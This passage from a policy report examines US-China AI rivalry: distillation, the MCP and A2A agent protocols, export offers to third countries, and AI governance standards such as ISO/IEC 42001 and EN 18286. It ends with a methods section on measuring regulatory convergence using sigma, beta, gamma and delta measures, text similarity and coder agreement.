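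It is harder to establish how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Jernite and colleagues argue that American companies' own figures undermine the official's view, because those figures show little access by DeepSeek. Anthropic, for example, reported in February 2026 that it had traced about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek and more than 13 million to MiniMax.

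The number of exchanges is weak evidence either way. The Shanghai researchers needed only about 5,000 answers for their project, and a developer may get more from a few thousand well-chosen solutions than from a million routine ones. But a few thousand examples are enough only because the model has already learned most of what it needs from its original training, which the Chinese developer had to pay for.

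Distillation also leaves the developer of the student model dependent on the developer of the teacher model, as the Shanghai researchers warned. If American companies managed to block distillation completely, Chinese models would keep the abilities they had already gained, but their developers would need another source of training examples to improve them further.

### How agents connect to tools and to each other

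AI agents need a common way to use other software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, connects a model to tools such as a calendar or a database. The application running the model gets a list of tools from an MCP server, with a description of each one and the inputs it needs. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs. The application then sends the model's request to the server and passes the result back.

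Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), introduced in April 2025, connects agents to other agents. Each agent publishes a "card" describing its skills, its address and how to log in. Another agent can send it a task, such as booking a hotel, and follow the task's progress without seeing how the first agent works internally. The two protocols use different messages, so a program written for one cannot read the other's messages. But they do different jobs, and one agent can use both.

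Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and Anthropic placed MCP in a new fund there that December. At the time, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers. NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards and open protocols, and to study agents' security and identity. So far it has acted more as a coordinator than as the author of a competing protocol.

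Chinese companies adopted MCP quickly. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all supported it by the spring of 2025, and Alipay released an MCP server that lets agents handle payments. Chinese companies still use MCP, even though Chinese programmers have developed an open-source alternative for communication between agents, the Agent Network Protocol, and Chinese standards committees have begun work on connecting agents.

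An application running Qwen can therefore call an American MCP server, and one running Claude can call a Chinese server, if the server's owner allows it. The owner may require a local phone number or bank account, or reject foreign connections. Governments already regulate identity and payments closely, so agents from the two countries will probably have trouble logging in and paying long before they have trouble exchanging messages.

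### Incompatible or off limits?

BCG's case combines two kinds of separation. A product may not work with the other country's technology, or it may work but a government or supplier forbids its use. Most of BCG's examples are of the second kind, including American models that Chinese customers cannot buy and cloud markets where foreign providers have a negligible share. Amazon and Microsoft both host DeepSeek's models on their American clouds, which they could not do if the stacks were incompatible at the model layer.

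BCG is right that CUDA code does not run unchanged on Ascend, but that was already true in 2024, when BCG found that companies could still mix the two stacks. Moving from CUDA to Ascend has since become easier because of DeepSeek's tools, torch_npu and Huawei's imitation of CUDA. The word "increasingly" is therefore hard to defend for chip software.

BCG has a better argument about the future. It expects each ecosystem to tune its models for its own chips, which would make switching between ecosystems more expensive even if nobody prohibited it. In an early sign of this, DeepSeek said in August 2025 that it had chosen a number format for its V3.1 model with forthcoming Chinese chips in mind, although Nvidia's Blackwell chips can also handle that format. A good test would be to run the same open-weight model on Ascend and Nvidia chips every few months and compare the cost per million tokens.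 If the difference kept growing, BCG's prediction would be coming true.

### How third countries choose

A July 2025 executive order set up the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of US companies offer other countries a complete package of chips, cloud services, models and applications. The US government provides diplomatic help and financing. China has no single equivalent program, but its companies sell most of the same products and services, and its government supports them abroad.

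| | American offer | Chinese offer |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mostly closed, available through the developer's service | Mostly open-weight, which customers can run themselves |
| Computing | Large data centres with Nvidia chips, including in the buyer's country | Huawei's cloud service; very few chips outside China |
| Government support | Financing and diplomatic backing for company groups | Training, and trade and infrastructure ties |
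| Main risk for the buyer | Washington may cut off access | American retaliation, and a limited supply of chips |

In June 2026, days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic had to switch the model off for everyone. Newer versions have since gone on sale. But a government choosing a model to build into its tax office has a recent example of an American model suddenly becoming unavailable, and no one can withdraw an open-weight model that the government has already downloaded.

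Washington also discourages the alternative. It has made some trade deals conditional on support for its export controls, including one with Malaysia in October 2025. In April 2026 the State Department told its diplomats to raise concerns about Chinese distillation with other governments, according to a Reuters story in Dawn, *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026).

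Huawei has begun to sell computing power instead of chips. Its Ascend 950 cloud service went on sale to overseas customers on 30 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Earlier that month, Huawei and several partners opened a data centre on China's southern coast to serve foreign customers, at a cost of about $150 million, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Huawei's cloud chief for Latin America said the company was also considering deploying Ascend chips there, according to Patrick's *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (2026). Foreign customers who rent chips in China do not need to import any, but they must send their data there, and the Chinese government could cut off the service.

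Both countries also train potential users. *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions* (Mbachu, 2026) describes an American-sponsored course for young people in Burkina Faso and a Chinese one in Suzhou for trainees from Indonesia and Laos. It is too early to know whether the trainees will keep using the products they learned on.

Adoption figures suggest that many countries have not committed to either American or Chinese AI. India has more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users, and BCG considers the country large enough to avoid choosing for now. The United Arab Emirates is building a huge data centre campus with American partners. DeepSeek is strongest where American services are restricted or absent. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 56 per cent of the market in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia. Elsewhere,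 a company can run a cheap Chinese model on a rented American cloud, without using a Chinese data centre.

### What comes with a borrowed model

A company that downloads a model also gets the behavior its developer trained into it. DeepSeek's R1 avoided questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings even when people ran it on their own computers. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer such questions and published the retrained model. Filters that a developer adds to its own website or app do not come with the download, so the same model may answer more freely on a user's machine.

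Safety refusals also come with the download, and users can train those away too. They can also be lost earlier, during distillation. If a developer trains the student model only on helpful answers, it gets few examples of the teacher refusing dangerous requests. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* warns that distilled models may lack the original's safeguards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a similar point in April 2026, but Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes him on guardrails that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". Those guardrails are political, and a student model could lose them but still refuse to explain how to make a weapon.

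The legal duties of a model's home country generally do not apply to organisations that run it abroad. Chinese rules on public AI services apply to companies serving people in China, so a Brazilian hospital that runs Qwen on its own computers does not have to register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. It must follow Brazilian law on patients and their data, as it would with an American model. The developer's licence still applies and may require the hospital to pay or credit the developer, but it does not give Chinese regulators authority over the hospital.

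If the hospital instead sends its questions to a server in China, the company running that server is subject to Chinese law, including any order to hand over data. The two arrangements can use identical parameters and give the same answers, but they expose the hospital to different governments.

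## The record of the standards bodies

In December 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how companies manage AI. Auditors certify companies against it, so two companies can hold the same certificate even if they run their AI on different chips in different countries. Standards bodies in China, Japan, Australia and much of Europe have since adopted the text, which makes it, on paper, one of the clearest cases of convergence in AI governance. But the standard has much more effect on how a company makes decisions than on which decisions it is allowed to make.

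### ISO/IEC 42001, from proposal to adoption

The standard came from SC 42, the international AI committee. The table gives the usual stages of such a project.

| Stage | What happens | What it takes to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A member proposes a project | Two-thirds of the members voting, and a handful that promise experts |
| Working drafts | Experts write and rewrite the text | Agreement within the group |
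| Committee draft | National bodies send comments, and the experts answer each one | Consensus, meaning no sustained opposition on important points |
| Enquiry | National bodies vote on a full draft over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of the committee's voting members in favour, and at most a quarter of all votes against |
| Final approval | They vote again, over eight weeks, if the text has changed in substance | The same |
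| National adoption | Each country decides whether to publish the text as its own standard | National rules |

A proposal that only one group of countries wants will usually fail. WAPI, China's wireless security standard, fell twelve votes short of a two-thirds majority in 2006. ISO sends ballot results to its members but does not normally publish them, so outsiders cannot easily find out which countries opposed a draft or what they wanted to change.

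To be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a company first decides which of its AI activities its management system will cover. It adopts an AI policy, names the people responsible and sets objectives. It then assesses the risks of its AI systems and, separately, their possible effects on individuals and society. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where training data came from and giving outsiders a way to report problems. The company can leave out a control if it writes down why. It must also audit itself regularly and fix the problems it finds.

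Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The software wrongly rejects 4 in 100 qualified applicants overall, but 6 in 100 of those from one ethnic minority. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company should look for effects like this, record them and decide what to do. It could conclude that the gap is acceptable by criteria it wrote itself, and an auditor could still pass the company, because the standard sets no maximum for such gaps.

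Australia adopted ISO/IEC 42001 in early 2024. China published an identical version that November as GB/T 45081, and Japan followed in 2025 with JIS Q 42001. Europe appears to have adopted it too, since BSI's *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026* refers to it as "BS EN ISO/IEC 42001", and "EN" marks a European standard. Members of CEN and CENELEC must publish every European standard unchanged and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it, so one European decision covers more than 30 countries. The standard is voluntary in all these places, including China, where the "T" in "GB/T" marks a recommended standard.

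### Why the EU wrote its own

The European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for meeting Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires a quality management system, although the standard had seemed an obvious fit. In its reply to an inquiry by the EU ombudswoman, the Commission cited "foundational differences" in the two texts' concepts of risk and in the purposes of their management systems.

ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which a company applies to its own objectives, so losing a large customer counts as a risk. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and is concerned with harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief by the Commission's scientists, had already called for standards built around risks to people.

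ISO/IEC 42001 would let the company with the hiring software decide that fixing the gap would cost more than the complaints. Article 17 requires the company's procedures to cover duties set by law, such as monitoring the software after sale and reporting serious incidents to the authorities. The Commission's contrast is slightly overstated, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies to assess effects on people, although it leaves them to judge the results.

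ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standard EN 18286 overlap enough that BSI offers companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 system a mapping from that system to their duties under the AI Act. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 has therefore done part of the work for EN 18286, but the certificate alone gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

### Europe's late standards

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Their joint committee, JTC 21, had until April 2025 to deliver them.

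Two months before that deadline, about a dozen officials read all the drafts. According to the European Commission, the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The officials used a checklist to assess whether the wording was clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and whether others could reproduce the tests. Engineers have long written such tests for plugs and lifts, but there is no agreed test for whether a doctor can effectively oversee an AI system that reads several hundred X-rays a day.

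*EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that by April 2025 the standards bodies expected the work to run into 2026. A briefing to the Council of the European Union that year asked national bodies for high-quality comments that reflected a national consensus, and for support for newly appointed experts. Poor comments and inexperienced participants had probably slowed the committee.

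In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC acted to speed up the development of standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The boards also allowed a draft to skip the usual final vote and be published after a successful enquiry.

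CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates the approval of EN 18286 to June 2026. In late October, eighteen months after the original deadline, European Parliament Research still listed EN 18286 as the only finished harmonised standard. The standards bodies would have to work unusually fast to finish the others by the end of the year.

### How the delay reached the law

Companies could in principle have complied with the AI Act without the standards, but each would have had to work out for itself what an "appropriate" level of accuracy meant, and an authority might later have disagreed. In the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Union cited late standards as one reason keeping the original date would raise costs unjustifiably. It also cited late guidance and member states that had not set up their supervisory authorities.

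In November 2025, the Commission first proposed that the high-risk duties start only once it had confirmed that standards or other support were ready, or by set dates at the latest. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. Parliament voted on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to the Official Journal of the European Union. The regulation took effect in late July, less than a week before most of the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun.

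Duties for systems in listed areas of use, such as hiring, now begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned. Duties for AI inside products begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. Under the original plan, companies would have had about fifteen months to apply the standards before the first duties began. If the remaining standards arrive at the end of 2026, companies will have eleven months.

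Until its design changes significantly, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them, and its maker can keep selling new units. Every product launched during the sixteen-month delay can gain this exemption. If the company with the hiring software starts selling it in November 2027 without significantly changing the design afterward, the company may never have to follow EN 18286 or show compliance with Article 17 in any other way.

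*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendment mostly bought time and left the law's excessive demands in place. Some companies and governments had asked for a pause in 2025 for similar reasons. The missing standards may therefore have been a convenient argument for delay as well as a real obstacle, and it is hard to say whether lawmakers would have kept the August 2026 date if JTC 21 had finished on time.

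### The argument over openness

The ombudswoman's inquiry began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Its *Bias baked in* (2025) argued that the technology industry dominated the committees and was writing the rules for its own products. The group asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committees' minutes, and to make consultants name their clients.

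The Commission replied that it did not have the experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert, and a code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who said what or whom they work for. The Commission also cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

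That result is inconclusive because experts described themselves, and an "independent" may be a consultant with a large technology company as a client. The complainant wanted to know about such ties. A head count also gives equal weight to someone who drafts text every week and someone who joins an occasional call. Some outside groups have real influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that produced EN 18286, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. But the four stakeholder organisations that the EU funds share only about €4.2 million a year for all their standards work, including AI.

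The legal dispute is about when a standard becomes law. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in access to them. The European Commission interprets the ruling as applying to a standard only after its reference appears in the Official Journal, and argues that releasing drafts and minutes would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. Under this interpretation, people can see the text once it has legal effect, but not who argued for which clause. They can comment on a draft during its public enquiry, but by then the experts have made most of the difficult choices.

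On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to ensure that the organisations writing the standards are more transparent. The request is not binding, and more openness might slow the remaining drafts, which the Commission has been pressing the committee to finish.

### What China's figures measure

China's market regulator, which oversees the country's standards administration, announced in November 2026 that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards. *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (People's Daily, 2026) reports that 29 are general and cover subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness. The other 49, from 15 technical bodies, are for particular sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing.

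China's domestic output is larger. An industry ministry official said the country had formulated nearly 200 "key standards" by August 2026, according to China Daily's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). That figure may include both national standards, which apply across the economy, and narrower industry standards.

Both figures come from agencies reporting on their own work. The international figure equals about 6 per cent of the roughly 1,400 AI and related standards in existing datasets, but the two counts probably use different definitions, which makes the true share hard to judge.

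When China leads a project, a Chinese expert has usually edited the text and managed the comments. Editors have an advantage because they choose the first wording and can shape what the group discusses. But they have to deal with other countries' objections, and the draft still needs two-thirds of the votes. Some projects produce a glossary or a collection of examples that nobody is expected to follow.

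Data on committee posts suggest that China's influence is growing from a low base. According to the US-China Business Council, the number of ISO committee secretariats that China held rose 73 per cent between 2011 and 2020, though Germany and the United States still held more. The United States runs the secretariat of SC 42. A secretariat organises meetings and documents and is supposed to be neutral, so the number a country holds is a better measure of its effort and access than of its results.

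Adoption would be better evidence. China's 3G standard, TD-SCDMA, also had international approval, but few operators abroad used it. Researchers could count how many countries have adopted each of the 78 standards as a national standard, how many laws and public contracts cite them, and how many foreign companies follow them. ISO already counts certificates by country for older management standards.

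### NIST's frameworks and crosswalks

The United States has relied more on voluntary guidance from NIST. The agency's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, sorts its recommendations into four functions: govern (assigning responsibility for AI risks), map (working out where a system will operate and whom it might affect), measure (testing the system), and manage (acting on the results). NIST does not certify companies for following the framework.

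NIST also publishes crosswalks, tables that match items in its framework to items in other documents, including ISO/IEC 42001, Singapore's AI Verify testing framework and Japan's guidelines for business. A company that has followed one document can use a crosswalk to find which parts of another it has probably covered.

One early crosswalk compares NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI with the OECD's AI principles and the draft AI Act. Its fairness row matches NIST's "fair", with harmful bias managed, to the OECD's "human-centred values and fairness" and the draft Act's provisions on non-discrimination and data governance. The match is reasonable because all three address the same problem.

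The company with the hiring software would still have to do quite different work under each. NIST's framework recommends that it evaluate bias and document the results. The OECD principle calls for it to respect fairness throughout the system's life but prescribes no test. From December 2027, the AI Act requires the company to examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take measures to correct them, and it can be fined if it does not.

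Europe sets extra conditions even on the test that revealed the gap between ethnic groups. Under the 2026 amendment, the company may use data on applicants' ethnicity to look for bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It must restrict who sees the data, must not pass it on, and must delete it once it has corrected the bias. None of these conditions follows from the crosswalk's row on fairness. A crosswalk is useful for finding gaps in a company's paperwork, but counting its matches would exaggerate how similar the duties are.

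The contents of NIST's framework have also become political. In July 2025 the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A crosswalk can stay in use after one government has changed its view of what the crosswalk should cover.

### Do international standards carry values with them?

Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that the country that sets the standards gives its companies an advantage and spreads its approach to governance. They worry that cheap Chinese open-weight models will entrench Chinese standards abroad and raise costs for American firms. Their best evidence that Chinese technical documents contain political choices is an AI safety benchmark from a Chinese government think tank. It tests models on "sensitive politics", including territorial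 sovereignty and historical issues. A foreign ministry that used the benchmark to choose a chatbot would apply Beijing's limits, perhaps without noticing.

But that benchmark is Chinese, and two-thirds of an international committee would be unlikely to vote for the same list. Governments can agree that a company should assess a chatbot's effects on society even if they disagree about whether it should discuss Taiwan. The history of ISO/IEC 42001 supports this more modest view of what standards do. China and Europe both accepted the text, but each wrote its own rules for the matters it cared about most. The EU drafted EN 18286, and China kept its content requirements for generative AI in domestic rules.

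Agreement on process still has some effect on substance. A company that has to assess how its software affects applicants creates a record that a court or journalist may later obtain, which is more than many countries required before. Definitions also spread from standards into regulation, and a regulator that adopts ISO's definition of risk may end up asking companies about the wrong harms.

Standards for particular products can pass on more of their drafters' design choices than general standards can, especially to countries with few specialists of their own. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were proposing facial recognition standards at the ITU, whose standards many developing countries adopt as policy. If a specification for city cameras requires the system to store faces and match them against a central database, a city that buys to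 that specification gets the database unless somebody asks to leave it out. China's 49 sectoral standards therefore deserve closer study than its 29 general ones, although they attract less attention.

China's market regulator also says that it and several other countries have drafted an international guideline on the risks of generative AI. It names deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models, which most governments would recognise as risks. If the final text covers only these risks, it will fit the view that international standards leave the contested limits to each state. If it also treats threats to social stability as a safety risk, and other countries still vote for it and adopt it, Wong and Fedasiuk will have much stronger evidence than a count of 78 projects.

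## Methods for measuring convergence

China adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a national standard, so the two texts clearly match, and no formal measure is needed. Laws are harder to compare. Two countries may both call for developers to test a model before release, but one fines developers who skip the test and the other only advises them to do it. Whether such rules have converged depends on what a researcher measures. Political scientists had the same problem in earlier studies of environmental policy, where a small change in method sometimes reversed the conclusion.

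### What to settle before measuring

In *Theoretical framework*, Holzinger and Knill treat any finding of convergence as specific to a particular policy feature, a stated group of jurisdictions and stated dates. Each of these choices can change the result.

*Methodological Pitfalls of Convergence Analysis* (Holzinger, 2006) uses the example of limits on sulphur in gas oil, a type of fuel. Among 17 countries, the limits grew further apart between 1990 and 2000, but they moved much closer together when Bulgaria, which had an unusual limit in 2000, is excluded. Including or excluding the EU could similarly reverse the result of a small study of AI laws.

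The choice of rules matters because governments spread their AI policy over many documents. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores a dated collection of official texts for each jurisdiction rather than its best-known law. A researcher who read only federal statutes would miss many state laws and conclude that the United States has few binding AI rules.

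The choice of date affects a comparison when a rule takes effect long after lawmakers pass it, as with the EU's postponed high-risk rules. A comparison of 2022 with 2026 would include those rules if it used adoption dates and exclude them if it used application dates.

The last choice is the level of comparison.

| Level | Question about a duty to test models | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Do the texts use the same terms? | The documents themselves |
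| Duty | Who must test what, and when? | Individual provisions |
| Binding force | Is it guidance, a legal duty, or a duty backed by penalties or outside checks? | The provision and the law around it |
| Enforcement | Does an authority act when developers skip the test? | Inspections, fines and staffing |
| Practice | Do developers run the test? | Test reports and outside evaluations |

Convergence tends to be weaker when the test of similarity is stricter. For environmental policy in the 1990s, Holzinger's convergence score was 0.51 for whether countries had a policy, but 0.18 for the exact limits they set. Results at one level are also a poor guide to results at the next. Holzinger and Knill studied laws but not their effects, partly because adopting a programme does not reliably predict whether anyone carries it out.

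### The four standard measures

Economists developed the first two measures to study whether poor countries were catching up with rich ones. The two can give different results. *The Classical Approach to Convergence Analysis* (Sala-i-Martin, 1996) found that incomes in 110 countries had spread further apart, although poorer countries grew faster once other differences between countries were controlled for.

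In the formulas below, *sᵢ* is the score of jurisdiction *i*, *m* is the average score and *N* is the number of jurisdictions. A higher score means a stricter rule.

**Sigma** convergence is a fall in the spread of scores, usually the standard deviation:

σ = √( Σ(sᵢ − m)² / N )

**Beta** convergence means that the laggards gain more than the leaders. The researcher fits a line that predicts each jurisdiction's change from its score at the first date:

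change in sᵢ = c + β × (first score of i) + error

Here *c* is a constant, and a negative β means that low scorers gained more. Not every study uses this sign convention. In Knill, Sommerer and Holzinger's *Degree and direction of environmental policy convergence*, a positive coefficient means that countries with lax rules were catching up.

**Gamma** convergence is a change in the rank order. The researcher takes every pair of jurisdictions and counts those in the same order at both dates (*p*) and those that have swapped places (*q*), ignoring ties:

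γ = (p − q) / (p + q)

A value of 1 means that no pair of countries has swapped ranks, and lower values mean more changes in rank. For example, the United States led on limits for carbon monoxide from cars until the EU set stricter ones in the 1990s. "Convergence" is a loose name for this, since countries can swap ranks without becoming more alike. If country X's score rose from 1 to 3 while Y's stayed at 2, X would have overtaken Y, but the gap between them would still be one point.

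**Delta** convergence is a fall in the average distance to a chosen model, *M*:

δ = Σ|sᵢ − M| / N

The model can be the strictest country, the laxest or the average one, and the researcher has to defend the choice.

### One example with conflicting results

Suppose a researcher scores four countries, A to D, on whether developers must test a model before release. A score of 0 means no rule, 1 means guidance, 2 means a legal duty and 3 means a legal duty with outside checks. At first, A and B score 0, and C and D score 1. A few years later, A and B have issued guidance and score 1, while C and D have passed laws with outside checks and score 3.

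| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (share of countries with any rule) | 50 per cent, then 100 per cent | Convergence |
| Sigma | Standard deviation of 0.5, then 1 | Divergence |
| Beta | A and B gain 1 point, C and D gain 2, so β = +1 | Divergence |
| Gamma | Four pairs keep their order and none swap, so γ = 1 | No change in rank |
| Delta, with a model score of 3 | Average distance of 2.5, then 1 | Convergence |

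A government could truthfully announce that all four countries now have a rule on testing and have moved towards the strictest version, even though their demands on developers differ more than before. In the terms of *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence* (Holzinger and Knill, 2005), this is divergence with movement in the same direction.

The four countries have also formed two blocs. A and B still match each other, as do C and D, but the gap between the pairs has doubled. An average over all four countries would hide this, so a study of rival technology ecosystems should report the spread within each bloc as well as the gap between the blocs.

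Delta depends heavily on the choice of model. If the model is the strictest country at each date, the average distance rises from 0.5 to 1, because the leaders have moved faster than the rest. The distance falls from 2.5 to 1 only if the researcher fixes the model at 3 for both dates.

The sigma result can also depend on the formula and the scoring. Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2009), in *Is There Convergence of National Environmental Policies?*, used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. In the example it falls from 1 to 0.5, which would count as convergence. The coefficient suits quantities with a natural zero, such as milligrams of zinc per litre, but is a bad choice for an invented scale. If the researcher numbered the same four categories from 1 to 4, it would be 0.33 at both dates, suggesting no change. The standard deviation does not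 depend on where the numbering starts, but it still assumes that each step on the scale is equally large. If outside checks added nothing to the score, C and D would end at 2 and the standard deviation would stay at 0.5.

Conflicts like these occur in real data. In the 1980s, countries with lax limits on carbon monoxide from cars were catching up with stricter ones, but the coefficient of variation rose. Knill and colleagues traced the rise to a few outliers. Among the middle half of the countries, the limits had moved closer together.

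### Comparing texts by their words

A computer can compare thousands of documents by treating each as a list of numbers, or vector. In the simplest version, each number is how often a word appears. Cosine similarity then measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

cosine = Σ(aᵢ × bᵢ) / ( √Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ² )

Suppose the only words that count are "model", "test" and "release". The first document uses them 1, 2 and 2 times, and the second uses them 2, 1 and 2 times. Multiplying the matching counts and adding the results gives 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Each document's vector of counts has a length of √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, so the cosine is 8 / (3 × 3), or about 0.89 out of a maximum of 1. Doubling every count in one document would leave the result unchanged, so a short guideline can match a long statute.

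Word counts work poorly for comparing duties. "Developers may release untested models" and "developers may not release untested models" have a cosine similarity of 0.91, although the first permits what the second bans. Many programs delete very common words before counting, often including "not", which raises the score to 1. By contrast, "developers shall test models before release" and "providers must evaluate systems prior to deployment" impose much the same duty but score 0 because they have no words in common.

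Newer methods use language models to build vectors that reflect meaning, which helps with the second mistake. They help less with the first, because the vectors for a ban and a permission on the same subject usually still end up close together.

Silva (2024, *Decoding Global AI Governance*) applied several of these methods to documents from 64 countries, the EU and the African Union, and interpreted high scores, such as 85 per cent for China and the EU, as signs of EU influence. Cosine similarity is the same whichever document comes first, so it cannot show who influenced whom. Scores also need to be compared with a baseline, because any two official documents about AI share a lot of vocabulary. Text similarity is most useful for finding passages that a person should then read.

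### Agreement between coders

Scoring a provision takes judgement, so two people may score the same one differently. Suppose two coders each read the same 100 documents and mark those that contain a duty to test models. Both mark 5 of the documents, and neither marks 85. Each coder also marks 5 that the other does not.

They agree on 90 per cent of the documents, which sounds reassuring. But each said no 90 times, so they would agree on 82 per cent by chance if they had handed out the same number of answers at random. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

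κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

The coders' agreement was mediocre. Of the 15 documents in which at least one coder saw a duty, they agreed on only five. For a scale from 0 to 3, weighted kappa counts a disagreement between 2 and 3 as less serious than one between 0 and 3.

Faveri and Bhasin stored the passage behind each code so that others can check their decisions, but their account of the method gives no figure for agreement between coders. Schwab and colleagues had an outside expert check the results for each jurisdiction. An expert on one jurisdiction is good at spotting a missing law but may not notice that coders applied the scale differently elsewhere. They also had one researcher cover each jurisdiction, so some differences between countries could reflect how the researchers worked. They tried to limit this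 with a shared eight-step test for deciding which documents to include.

Researchers now use language models for part of this work, and Schwab and colleagues used them for much of their extraction. Running the same model twice is a weak substitute for a second coder, because both runs may misread a clause in the same way.

### Recording absent rules

Holzinger compared every pair among 24 countries on 40 environmental policies. When she counted two countries as alike only if both had a policy, similarity rose from 3 per cent of the maximum in 1970 to 65 per cent in 2000. When she also counted pairs in which neither country had one, similarity fell from 82 to 74 per cent. She prefers the first method because the countries were plainly building up similar sets of policies.

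For AI, the better method depends on the research question. If two countries have no testing rule, a study of the burden on firms can reasonably treat them as alike, because neither requires developers to test. A study of whether governments agree on how to regulate AI should not treat them as alike, because neither country has decided anything yet.

The scored example treats A and B as alike at the first date because both have a 0. Holzinger and colleagues also tracked only the countries that already had a rule at the start. In the example, that leaves C and D, which match at both dates, so the divergence disappears.

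Researchers should also record a zero only after searching for relevant rules. Schwab and colleagues recorded a "confirmed absence" only after searching every type of source on their list and asking an outside expert whether they had missed anything. Where they could not finish the search, they wrote "coverage uncertain". South Africa had no relevant rules by their test, and its one candidate, a draft policy, had been withdrawn in April 2026. If the researcher in the example had overlooked early guidance in A and B, actual coverage would have been 100 per cent at both dates, and the apparent convergence would have resulted from an incomplete search.

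### Translation

Faveri and Bhasin left out strategies that were not available in English. This keeps the coding consistent, but governments that publish in English may write partly for foreign readers. That could make the remaining documents look more alike than national policies are.

Translation can also change a score. Chinese laws use the word 应当 (*yingdang*) for a legal duty, which some translators render as "shall" and others as "should". A coder who reads "should" might record a duty as guidance. Schwab and colleagues kept each provision in both the original language and English. For Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean, which nobody on the team read well enough, they used AI translation, translated the result back to check it, and sent discrepancies to experts. Translating back might not catch a duty mistranslated as "should", since "should" can easily become 应当 again, but a lawyer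 who works in the language probably would.

### Telling copying from coincidence

None of these measures identifies a cause. Governments that copy a foreign model can get the same scores as governments that respond independently to the same problem.

Arbitrary details shared by two sets of rules are good evidence of copying. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. No accident or experiment justifies that exact number, so a country that adopted it probably took it from the EU. California's law on frontier models uses 10²⁶, as President Biden's 2023 executive order did, which suggests that its drafters took the figure from an American source. A shared duty to report serious accidents is much weaker evidence, because many governments would think of it themselves.

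Two laws can also share a source without either copying the other. The Council of Europe's AI convention bases its definition of an AI system on the OECD's, and any country can do the same. Consultation papers, earlier drafts and interviews with officials are the best way to find out where a clause came from. With enough countries, a researcher can also test whether those in regular contact grow more alike than those that face the same problem separately. But neighbours tend to share both contacts and problems, which makes the two influences hard to separate.

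### A protocol

1. Write down the question, the jurisdictions, the rules and the two dates. Decide whether a rule counts from its adoption or from the day it applies.
2. Choose the level of comparison. If the study covers several levels, score each one separately.
3. Define every score with an example before coding begins, and try the scale on a few countries outside the study.
4. Search the same types of source for every jurisdiction at both dates. Save the original text, and record each gap as either a confirmed absence or an unfinished search.
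5. Have two people code every provision separately, with a reader of the original language checking the legal terms. Report kappa as well as simple agreement.
6. Decide which measure answers the question before calculating anything, then report coverage, sigma, beta, gamma and delta together.
7. Repeat the calculation without each jurisdiction in turn, with the other treatment of absent rules, and with different spacing between the scores. Say which results change.
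8. Investigate copying separately, starting with shared details that are hard to explain any other way.
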